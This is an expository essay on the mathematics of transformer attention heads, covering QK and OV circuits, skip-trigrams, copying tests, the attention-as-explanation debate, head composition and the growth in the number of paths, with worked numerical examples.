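# Mathematical descriptions of attention heads and the complexity of their interactions

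## What an attention head does and what a description of it must explain

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses some version of it. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. Training sets their weights, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a particular head does.

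There are many attention heads to explain. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026), Lin and Chanin announced that visitors to Neuronpedia, a website for looking inside language models, could browse more than 36,000 heads across 37 models, or roughly a thousand per model. The site uses a tool from the AI company Anthropic, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues presented in *HeadVis* (2026), for seeing how a single head behaves over a wide range of text. A mathematical description aims to go further than these visualizations and state what the head computes, briefly enough for a person to follow and precisely enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

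### From text to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. This is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector kept at each position of the text. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

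Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, a layer does this to the residual stream x:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At each position separately, the MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one number per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax (explained below) converts those numbers into probabilities. Like most mathematical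 treatments of heads, the equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

Without attention, the model would process each position separately. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", since that prediction requires only the current token, but it could not use earlier tokens, however many MLPs it had.

### One head, step by step

At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query encodes what sort of position would be relevant to this one, the key encodes what sort of position this is, and the value holds what the head passes on if another position attends to this one.

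Suppose a text has three tokens and the head's query at the third is (2, 1, 0, 0). To get the attention score for each token, the head takes the dot product of this query with the token's key, multiplying entry by entry and adding up, then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query, here √4 = 2. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11.

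| Position | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The weights sum to one and form the attention pattern for this reading position. The head uses them to average the values: 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33). It then multiplies this average by an output matrix, which brings it back to the full length of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream at the third position.

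Vaswani and colleagues wrote everything up to the averaging as one formula, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d_k for the length of a query:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The division by √d_k helps training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. When scores are large, the softmax barely responds to small changes in them, and learning stalls. In models that predict the next token, the head also applies a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and so gives it a weight of zero.

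Two features of this arithmetic cause trouble later on. First, the softmax makes each weight depend on the whole text up to the reading position, although each score depends on only one pair of positions. Deleting the first token from the example leaves the scores 1 and 0 and raises the weight on the original position 2 from 0.24 to 0.73, even though its key and the query are unchanged. Second, a large weight need not mean a large contribution. If the first value had been (0, 0), two thirds of the attention would have gone to a position that contributed nothing. The attention pattern alone therefore describes only half of the head. The two halves separate cleanly. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values and the output matrix determine what it moves. Each half reduces to a single matrix, the QK circuit for the first and the OV circuit for the second.

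### Many heads, one sum

A single head can return only one average per position, which blurs information from different positions. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight heads side by side in each attention block, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, in a stream of 512 numbers per position. They joined the eight results end to end and multiplied the resulting vector by one large output matrix, a formulation that makes the heads look thoroughly mixed.

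They aren't, as Elhage and colleagues showed in one line of algebra. Let r₁ and r₂ be the averages from two heads, and cut the output matrix W into the block of columns that meets r₁ and the block that meets r₂. Then

[W₁ W₂] · (r₁ stacked on r₂) = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂

Suppose two heads return the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Multiplying the matrix by the joined vector (3, 5) gives (13, 5). Multiplying each head's number by its own column of the matrix and adding the results, 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (2, 1), also gives (13, 5). Engineers prefer the joined version because one big multiplication runs faster. The sum is better for understanding the model because it gives each head its own output matrix and a separate vector for what it added to the stream.

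The outputs of the heads in one layer add together, but their effects need not add, because later MLPs apply a nonlinear function to the total and later heads compute their queries, keys and values from it.

### Features, and the tools for finding them

To interpret the vectors that heads move around, researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input, such as "this word is part of a French phrase". Researchers look for directions because the individual numbers in the residual stream are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the numbers would change but the model would behave identically.

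Neurons, the entries in the middle of an MLP, looked like better candidates because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they often do not line up with features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this mismatch by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A neuron then responds to several unrelated things. Superposition works if the features are sparse, so that few occur at once and they seldom interfere. The residual stream is crowded as well. Elhage and colleagues (2021) estimated that halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLPs below hold a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

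A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to pull apart the features crowded into an activation vector. It rewrites the vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as x has dimensions, according to Zhang and colleagues. Training penalises the error ‖x − x̂‖² between the vector and its reconstruction x̂, as well as the sum of the feature strengths. The second penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. The reconstruction is never perfect, and different SAEs break the same activations into different features. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of an MLP and reproduces the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation as well as represent the result.

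Ablation is a crude way to test what a component does. A researcher removes the component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and sees how the prediction changes. A variant called patching replaces the output with one from a run on a different text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how work on heads moved from visualising them to intervening on them in this way. The 2017 paper belongs to the visualising stage. It printed some attention patterns and remarked that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence, which was only a reasonable hunch.

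### Three meanings of "complexity"

The "complexity" of attention can mean any of three things. The most common is the amount of computation it requires. A head computes a score for every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. This matters a great deal for hardware costs but has little to do with understanding heads.

How many heads a task needs, and how large they must be, is a separate question about the task itself, and in principle one can answer it by proof, without examining any trained model. The length of a correct description of what a model's heads do depends on the particular weights that training produced. This discussion covers both, and they can differ greatly.

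In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on the toy task of returning the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. One layer with one head and no MLP was enough to reach an average accuracy of 0.9992. The head's method is also simple to describe. Its attention scores rise by about 1.24 for each step up in number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the next one down, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

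The team tested whether that account is correct and complete by turning explanations into proofs that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. A proof that uses no understanding of the model has to run it on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2^47 operations and guarantees the full accuracy of 0.9992. A proof that treats the head's two circuits and the direct route past the head separately takes about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees 0.9531. A proof that relies more heavily on the short account takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 0.70.

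The guarantee drops, even though the models do not get worse, because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, and the effects of these assumptions add up. Even for one head that finds a maximum, a complete explanation is much longer than a simplified one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, think highly of the method but noted that nobody yet knew how to get informative guarantees of this kind from much larger models.

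### What a good description has to do

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". As a result, two accounts can contradict each other and both look valid, as happened in a case Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall, where two teams published analyses of the same small algorithmic task. Still, recent proposals overlap a good deal, and together they support four requirements for a mechanistic description.

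A description of an attention head should match the head's computation as well as its outputs. "Sort the four numbers and return the last" predicts the toy model's outputs almost perfectly, but it is a false account of the head, which does no sorting. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and reserve explanatory faithfulness for accounts whose intermediate steps match the model's own. They also want descriptions to compose, so that combining the descriptions of the parts gives the behaviour of the whole.

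It should also be shorter than the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the complete record of every number a network computes on its way from an input to an output. That record is causal, accurate and testable (it even amounts to a proof that this input gives this output), and it explains nothing, because it compresses nothing. Gauderis and colleagues put the trade-off in terms of description length, counted in bits:

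L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right measures complexity. The second measures how much correction the explanation needs where it departs from the model, so it is small when the explanation is faithful. They propose setting a limit on unfaithfulness and looking for the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the total. This is possible because a trained network, unlike most objects of science, is fully available for checking. An explanation's length depends on what the reader already knows, and they concede that no universal measure exists.

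A description must also predict what the head does on new text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation fits the data researchers had when they wrote it from how well it predicts data they had not seen, much like the distinction between training and test performance. This matters for heads because it is easy to name a pattern after looking at fifty examples and never test it on others.

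A description of a head must also correctly predict the effects of interventions. The short account of the toy model implies that the order of the four numbers is irrelevant, so deleting the part of the scores that depends on position should not reduce accuracy. Gross and colleagues deleted it, and average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Most ablations provide weaker evidence than this one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress the difference between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. A fall in accuracy after a head is removed is consistent with many explanations of its function. The fall may also misrepresent the size of the head's contribution, because later components partly compensate for the missing head, by amounts that vary between inputs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues propose stating the supposed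 operation first, then deriving from it which quantities should change under an intervention and which should not.

Meeting one of these demands can make the others harder to meet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives examples of explanations that meet some but not others: a dictionary of clean, readable features that play no part in producing the behaviour, a faithful circuit too large for anyone to understand, and a circuit that works on only one part of a benchmark.

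All of them also assume that we have chosen the right thing to describe. The head is a natural choice because the architecture is already divided into heads and their outputs add. Hu and colleagues would treat even that choice as a hypothesis to test. They point to evidence that a model's algorithm can stay much the same through training, and from small models to larger ones, while the particular components that carry it out change.

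## One head as a matrix for where to look and a matrix for what to move

A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, for its queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues rewrote its arithmetic to use only two matrices. The head still computes the same thing, but the new form lets researchers read part of its behaviour directly from the weights.

### From four matrices to two

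Write x_j for the residual stream at position j, and A_ij for the attention weight that reading position i gives to position j. The head's output takes three steps:

v_j = W_V x_j (the value at each position)

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j (the weighted average)

h(x)_i = W_O r_i (the output)

Substituting each line into the next, and moving W_O inside the sum, gives

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The weights A_ij only mix positions, and the matrix W_O W_V only changes the vector at one position. With the vectors for all positions stacked as the columns of x, Elhage and colleagues write this as

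h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The symbol ⊗ denotes a tensor product, which here applies A across positions and W_O W_V within each position. In ordinary matrix notation, the right-hand side is W_O W_V x Aᵀ.

The scores simplify in the same way. The dot product of the query W_Q x_i with the key W_K x_j equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Here the softmax acts on each row, the mask hides later positions, and the weights include the factor 1/√d_k. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit, written W_QK, and W_O W_V is the OV circuit, written W_OV.

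Both are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but they have low rank, meaning that information passes through them in few independent directions. A typical model in the 2021 work had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each circuit is therefore a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. This form is used only for analysis, because running a model with it would waste a lot of computation.

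The four original matrices contain arbitrary choices that the products W_QK and W_OV do not. For example, the query (2, 1, 0, 0) and the key (2, 0, 0, 0) have dot product 4. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, these become (4, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and their dot product is still 4. More generally, for any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q with S W_Q and W_K with (Sᵀ)⁻¹ W_K leaves W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged, and a similar change to W_V and W_O leaves W_OV = W_O W_V unchanged. So if the seventeenth entry of a head's keys happens to be large on verbs, that may depend on which of the infinitely many equivalent versions of the matrices we use.

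### Freezing the patterns

A head is not linear overall, because A itself depends on x. Elhage and colleagues address this with a thought experiment in which we run the model twice on the same text. We record every attention pattern on the first run, then use those patterns in place of the computed ones on the second. If the model has attention heads but no MLPs, and we ignore layer normalisation, the logits (the numbers that the final softmax turns into probabilities) are then a linear function of the input tokens.

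Linearity lets one split a prediction into contributions from each head and each position that add up exactly to the total. But this treats the attention patterns as fixed. If a word in the text changes, the recorded patterns may no longer be right, and the linear account doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

This trick is still used beyond the small models it was developed on. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, calls it a standard way to divide the work into two steps: understanding what the model does given its attention patterns, and understanding why it has those patterns. The paper's method covers only the first step, and the paper lists the missing attention circuits among its limitations.

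### A one-layer model as a set of tables

A model with no layers is the embedding matrix W_E followed by the unembedding matrix W_U. Their product, W_U W_E, can at best approximate bigram statistics, which measure how often each token follows another.

Now add one layer of attention heads, still without MLPs. The model is a product of three factors (embed, attend, unembed), and the middle factor is a sum of the unchanged stream and the heads' outputs. Multiplying out gives

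logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t

where t encodes the tokens, h runs over the heads, and Id means that nothing moves between positions. The bigram term survives, and each head adds one term of its own.

Each head's term is determined by two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E holds the attention score from any present token to any earlier token. W_U W_OV W_E holds the amount by which attending to any token raises or lowers the logit of any possible next token. A pair of entries, one from each table, describes what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram: an earlier token, a gap, the present token, and a next token whose probability changes. In one of their examples, "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the present token is "K", which raises the logit of "nes", the next part of "Knesset". Another example arises because a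 name such as "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph".

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's expanded OV matrix has 50,000² = 2.5 billion entries. Individual entries are also hard to interpret. An entry may be near zero because another head already does that job. QK entries for different reading tokens can't be compared directly, because adding the same constant to all of one token's scores leaves its attention pattern unchanged. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is clear but there is too much content for anyone to keep in mind.

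### Why "keep … in mind" also produces "keep … in bay"

Splitting a head into two tables limits what it can express. Call the earlier token a, the present token b and the next token c. The head's effect has the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

The attention weight f₁ does not depend on the next token, and the OV effect f₂ does not depend on the present one.

Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Let it put a weight of 0.5 on "keep" when reading from "in" and 0.25 when reading from "at", and let "keep", if fully attended to, add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 6 to that of "bay". The head then makes these additions:

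| Present token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| "at" | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 |

The head promotes "in mind" and "at bay" as intended, but also "in bay" and "at mind". Different numbers cannot fix this, because the two diagonal products in any table of this form are equal (here 2 × 1.5 = 3 × 1) and attention weights are never negative. If both wanted entries are positive, both unwanted ones are too.

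The rest of the model can compensate. The bigram term can lower "mind" after "at", though it will do so whether or not "keep" came earlier, and two separate heads could store one phrase each. Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and say they saw them often in their one-layer models, although they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting and did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy. They also expect larger models to partly mask such errors. I think the name is slightly harsh, since, as they grant, storing the phrases in factored form is probably worthwhile overall. But the example shows that we can use the two-matrix description to predict a specific mistake from the weights alone.

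### Testing whether a head copies

Many of the largest entries in these tables describe copying, where attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of M = W_U W_OV W_E to detect copying without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector v of M is a combination of tokens that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The combination might be all plural words, or one word in its various capitalisations.

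In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common and many are complex. In contrast, 10 of the 12 trained heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree by this measure, and inspecting the tables by hand led to the same conclusion. The calculation takes little compute even though M is large. The non-zero eigenvalues of a product AB are the same as those of BA, so one can work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one.

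The test can mislead, however. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

M = [ −1 −2 ; 3 4 ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet attending to the first token changes the logits by the first column, (−1, 3), which lowers the token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average over the vocabulary. They do not guarantee it for any given token.

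It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often found heads that copy the gender, number and tense of nearby words but not the tokens themselves. This information helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. They tried other definitions of copying, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, and these mostly gave similar results. They continued to treat the eigenvalue test as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

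### The same circuits in terms of features

Tokens were the only readable units available in 2021. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework, restated it in terms of features in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). For a feature X, such as "this token is a plural noun", he defines the related features prev(X), which means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which pushes the model to produce a token with property X.

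Several kinds of head then have one-line descriptions. A copying head's OV circuit maps X to say(X). A previous-token head attends one position back, and its OV circuit maps X to prev(X). An induction head has the same OV circuit as a copying head. Its QK circuit matches a query containing X with a key containing prev(X), so an earlier head must have written prev(X) at the key's position.

This restatement also explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, the embedding vectors serve roughly as the X features of very early layers, and the unembedding vectors serve as the say(X) features of very late ones. Multiplying W_OV by the embedding and unembedding matrices therefore picks out the part of the circuit that runs from X to say(X). If the head copies, that part should be close to diagonal with positive diagonal entries, so its eigenvalues should be positive. In the middle of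 a deep model, the embeddings don't describe the contents of the residual stream well, so one needs features extracted from the activations.

The note reports no experiments. In the introduction, Olah asks readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting, and much of it describes how he expects the circuits to look. Whether real heads fit such neat rules depends partly on the features, which sparse autoencoders recover imperfectly. Later methods test the expectation about scores by splitting them feature by feature.

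### Where the two-matrix description strains

**Competition in the softmax.** An earlier token's contribution depends on the rest of the text, because the softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens. Reading skip-trigrams off the tables hides this dependence. Suppose a token P has a score of 0 and adds 2 to some logit when fully attended to, while a token N has a score of 5 and adds nothing. Suppose also that the rest of the text contributes 1 to the softmax total and nothing to the logit.

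| Earlier tokens present | Weight on P | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0 |
| P only | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| N only | – | 0 |
| P and N | 1 / 150.4 = 0.007 | 0.013 |

If P and N made fixed, separate contributions, the last row would equal the second plus the third, which is 1. Token N has removed P's contribution without writing anything itself. A one-layer model can therefore compute things that no sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams can, and a researcher cannot tell how much one entry in the QK table will matter without knowing which other tokens tend to be present. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a side note that the pattern depends on all the earlier tokens. The formula for A is exact, and the approximation comes only from reading its entries one by one.

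**Layer normalisation.** Before each block reads the residual stream, most models subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation σ, and apply a learned scale and shift. Everything here except the division is linear or a constant shift, so one can fold it into the neighbouring matrices. Leaving the shifts aside, the score becomes

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j)

The factor σ_i is the same for every position that i might attend to, so it makes the pattern sharper or flatter. The factor σ_j differs from key to key and can change which position gets the most attention. In the first layer the stream holds only embeddings, which can be normalised in advance. In later layers, σ depends on everything earlier layers wrote to the stream. Elhage and colleagues treat σ as a variable weight on each term of the expansion, and concede that this makes it hard to compare terms that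 pass through different layers.

The equations so far contain only tokens, but a head also needs information about how far apart two positions are. The models in the 2021 work add a position vector p_i to the stream just before computing queries and keys. The score (x_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + p_j) then has four parts, and the token table captures only one of them. Position mattered little for most heads in the one-layer models, but a few attended mainly by position. One of these always attended to the current token or the one before it.

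Many current models use rotary encoding instead. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position, at a different speed for each pair. Write R_i for the rotation at position i. Rotating the query by R_i and the key by R_j leaves only the difference between the positions in the score:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K x_j

The head now has a separate QK matrix, W_Qᵀ R_d W_K, for each distance d instead of a single one for all distances. If a single pair of coordinates turns by one radian per position, and the query and key are both (1, 0), the score is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1, −0.42 at distance 2 and −0.99 at distance 3. A real head adds up the scores from many such pairs, some of which turn so slowly that distance hardly affects their scores.

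Rotary encoding also weakens the claim that query and key coordinates are arbitrary. The matrix S from earlier must now leave every R_d intact, so it cannot mix coordinates from different pairs (assuming that no two pairs turn at the same speed). Only pairs that turn quickly are useful for telling neighbouring positions apart, so each pair has a fixed meaning, even if the two numbers within it do not. Rotary encoding does not affect the OV circuit.

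### Are attention weights explanations?

Before anyone described heads as pairs of circuits, researchers highlighted the words with large attention weights and presented them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averaged those vectors, using the attention weights, to classify the text or answer a question. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

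Neither held reliably. The rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. For many texts, randomly shuffling the weights barely changed the output, and a search could often find weights on entirely different words that gave nearly the same answer. One exception was when the network predicted from a hospital summary that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights did change that prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

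Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search treated each text separately and set the weights by hand instead of computing them from the model's parameters. It could adjust well over a hundred numbers and had to preserve only a single yes-or-no output, so its success was unsurprising. They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On a news task, a model with learned attention had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.964, and a model forced to weight every word equally scored 0.960. They argued that attention doesn't explain a model's output on a task that doesn't need it.

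They then trained whole adversarial models to match the original predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights could not be moved as far from the originals as in the per-text search. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old, they used each set in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On the anaemia dataset, one of the four, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. They concluded that attention can provide one possible explanation of a prediction, though not necessarily the only one, and that it matters whether one wants an explanation that is plausible to people or one that is faithful to the model.

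Plausibility should be tested on people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) measured whether attention weights increased people's trust in and reliance on the model, using only tasks where the weights do track importance. They concluded that attention fails as an explanation even on those tasks.

The models in these experiments are now outdated, but the two-matrix form helps explain the results. A position's contribution is A_ij W_OV x_j, and the attention weight is only one factor in it. If W_OV x_j is nearly the same at every position, shuffling the weights will hardly change the output. Recurrent networks may well produce this situation, because the vector at each word already carries information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace also guessed that this was the cause, and their control fits that guess. When they replaced the recurrent network with one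 that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

A partial remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, as Elhage and colleagues do in their diagrams. When nothing relevant is present, heads often attend to a token with a tiny value vector, and the scaled weights show that almost nothing moves from that token.

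"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" replies to critics that an attention pattern is safe to interpret when a head acts alone, reading token embeddings and writing straight to the logits. This is no longer safe when heads compose, because an attended position then also contains information that earlier heads moved there from other positions. A head whose pattern looks trivial, such as one that always attends one token back, may also be essential to a later head.

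## Heads that build on other heads, and the growth in the number of paths

From the second layer on, a head can build on what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to which of the later head's matrices picks up the earlier head's output. With the superscript 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the later one, they are:

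| Kind | The earlier output enters the later head's | Matrices that join the two heads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | queries | (W²_QK)ᵀ W¹_OV | where the later head attends, given what is at the reading position |
| K-composition | keys | W²_QK W¹_OV | where the later head attends, given what is at the other positions |
| V-composition | values | W²_OV W¹_OV | what the later head moves |

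Two heads in different layers need not interact at all. In a stream of 768 dimensions, a head with 64 dimensions reads from and writes to small subspaces. If the subspace the earlier head writes to doesn't overlap with those the later head reads from, the later head's computation is unaffected. But Taylor (2024) points out in a footnote to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* that twelve such heads can together fill all 768 dimensions, so unless their outputs are small, a fair number of heads in one layer must interact with heads in the layer before.

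### Two layers multiplied out

Take an attention-only model with two layers and freeze its attention patterns. Like the one-layer model, it is a product, now with a factor for each of the two layers:

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ A² ⊗ W²_OV) (Id + Σ A¹ ⊗ W¹_OV) (Id ⊗ W_E) t

Each Σ runs over the heads of one layer. Multiplying out the brackets turns the product of layers into a sum of routes from input to output, which is why Elhage and colleagues call the step path expansion:

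logits = [ Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ A^h ⊗ W_U W^h_OV W_E + Σ (A²A¹) ⊗ W_U W²_OV W¹_OV W_E ] t

The direct path and the single-head terms, which now cover the heads of both layers, have the same form as in the one-layer model. The last sum, which is new, pairs every second-layer head with every first-layer head. Each pair is a case of V-composition.

We can follow one pair by hand. The earlier head leaves the vector Σ_k A¹_jk W¹_OV x_k at position j. The later head then collects these vectors at position i:

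Σ_j A²_ij W²_OV (Σ_k A¹_jk W¹_OV x_k) = Σ_k (Σ_j A²_ij A¹_jk) W²_OV W¹_OV x_k

The bracket on the right is entry (i, k) of the matrix product A²A¹, so the pair has the same form as a single head with attention pattern A²A¹ and OV matrix W²_OV W¹_OV. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head.

For example, suppose the later head, attending from position 3, puts weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on positions 1 to 3, and the earlier head's pattern has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.2). The virtual head's weight on position 1 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.43 for position 2 and 0.10 for position 3. The three weights add up to one, as they do for any product of attention patterns.

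If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no ordinary heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide whatever is useful from that position. They also expect virtual heads to suit small tasks, because an ordinary head has one attention pattern and 64 dimensions, which is a lot for a fact such as whether the text is in the first or third person.

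### Why attention patterns don't multiply out

Q- and K-composition have no such tidy form. Let u_i be the vector that one earlier head wrote at position i. The later head's score is then

(x_i + u_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + u_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + u_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_QK u_j + u_iᵀ W_QK u_j

The first term compares the two tokens, the second is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth involves both. The terms add up exactly to the score, but their effects on the attention weight don't add, because the score first passes through the softmax.

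Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores are both 0, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. If either Q-composition or K-composition alone adds 2 to the first position's score, its weight rises by 0.38 to 0.88. If both add 2, the weight rises to 0.98. Adding the two separate gains would instead give 1.26, which is impossible because a weight can't exceed 1.

In V-composition, the earlier pattern A¹ multiplies a later pattern A² that we can treat as given. In Q- and K-composition, A¹ is inside the softmax that produces A². Elhage and colleagues distinguish moving information twice, which is still moving information, from changing where another head attends. Freezing the attention patterns therefore hides Q- and K-composition entirely, because the recorded patterns already include their whole effect.

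Taylor writes down an expansion of the full two-layer model, treating each layer as a single unit. A second-layer head can take each of its queries, keys and values from either the embeddings or the first layer, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 terms. The direct path and the first layer on its own bring the total to ten. Three of these terms involve no composition, three involve one kind, and four involve two or three kinds. He notes that the expansion is not strictly true, because the softmax does not act on each term separately. He compares it to perturbation theory in physics, which starts from a simple system and adds corrections. The expansion is useful only if the first few corrections account for most of the difference between the simple system and the full one.

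### Counting the terms

With frozen attention patterns, each path from input to logits either goes through one of the H heads in a layer or skips that layer. A model with L attention-only layers therefore has (1 + H)^L paths. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths, of which 1 is the direct path, 24 go through a single head and 144 go through two. Twelve layers of 12 heads, the same layer and head counts as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, give about 2.3 × 10¹³ paths.

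Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, sort the paths by length. The number that go through exactly l heads is C(L, l) · H^l, where C(L, l) counts the ways to choose l layers out of L. For twelve layers of 12 heads:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10¹² |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² |

More than three quarters of all paths go through 11 or 12 heads. If every path mattered equally, describing the model in terms of paths would be impractical. But these trillions of paths aren't independent, because they all come from the weights and attention patterns of the same 144 heads. Training therefore can't adjust one long path without changing many others.

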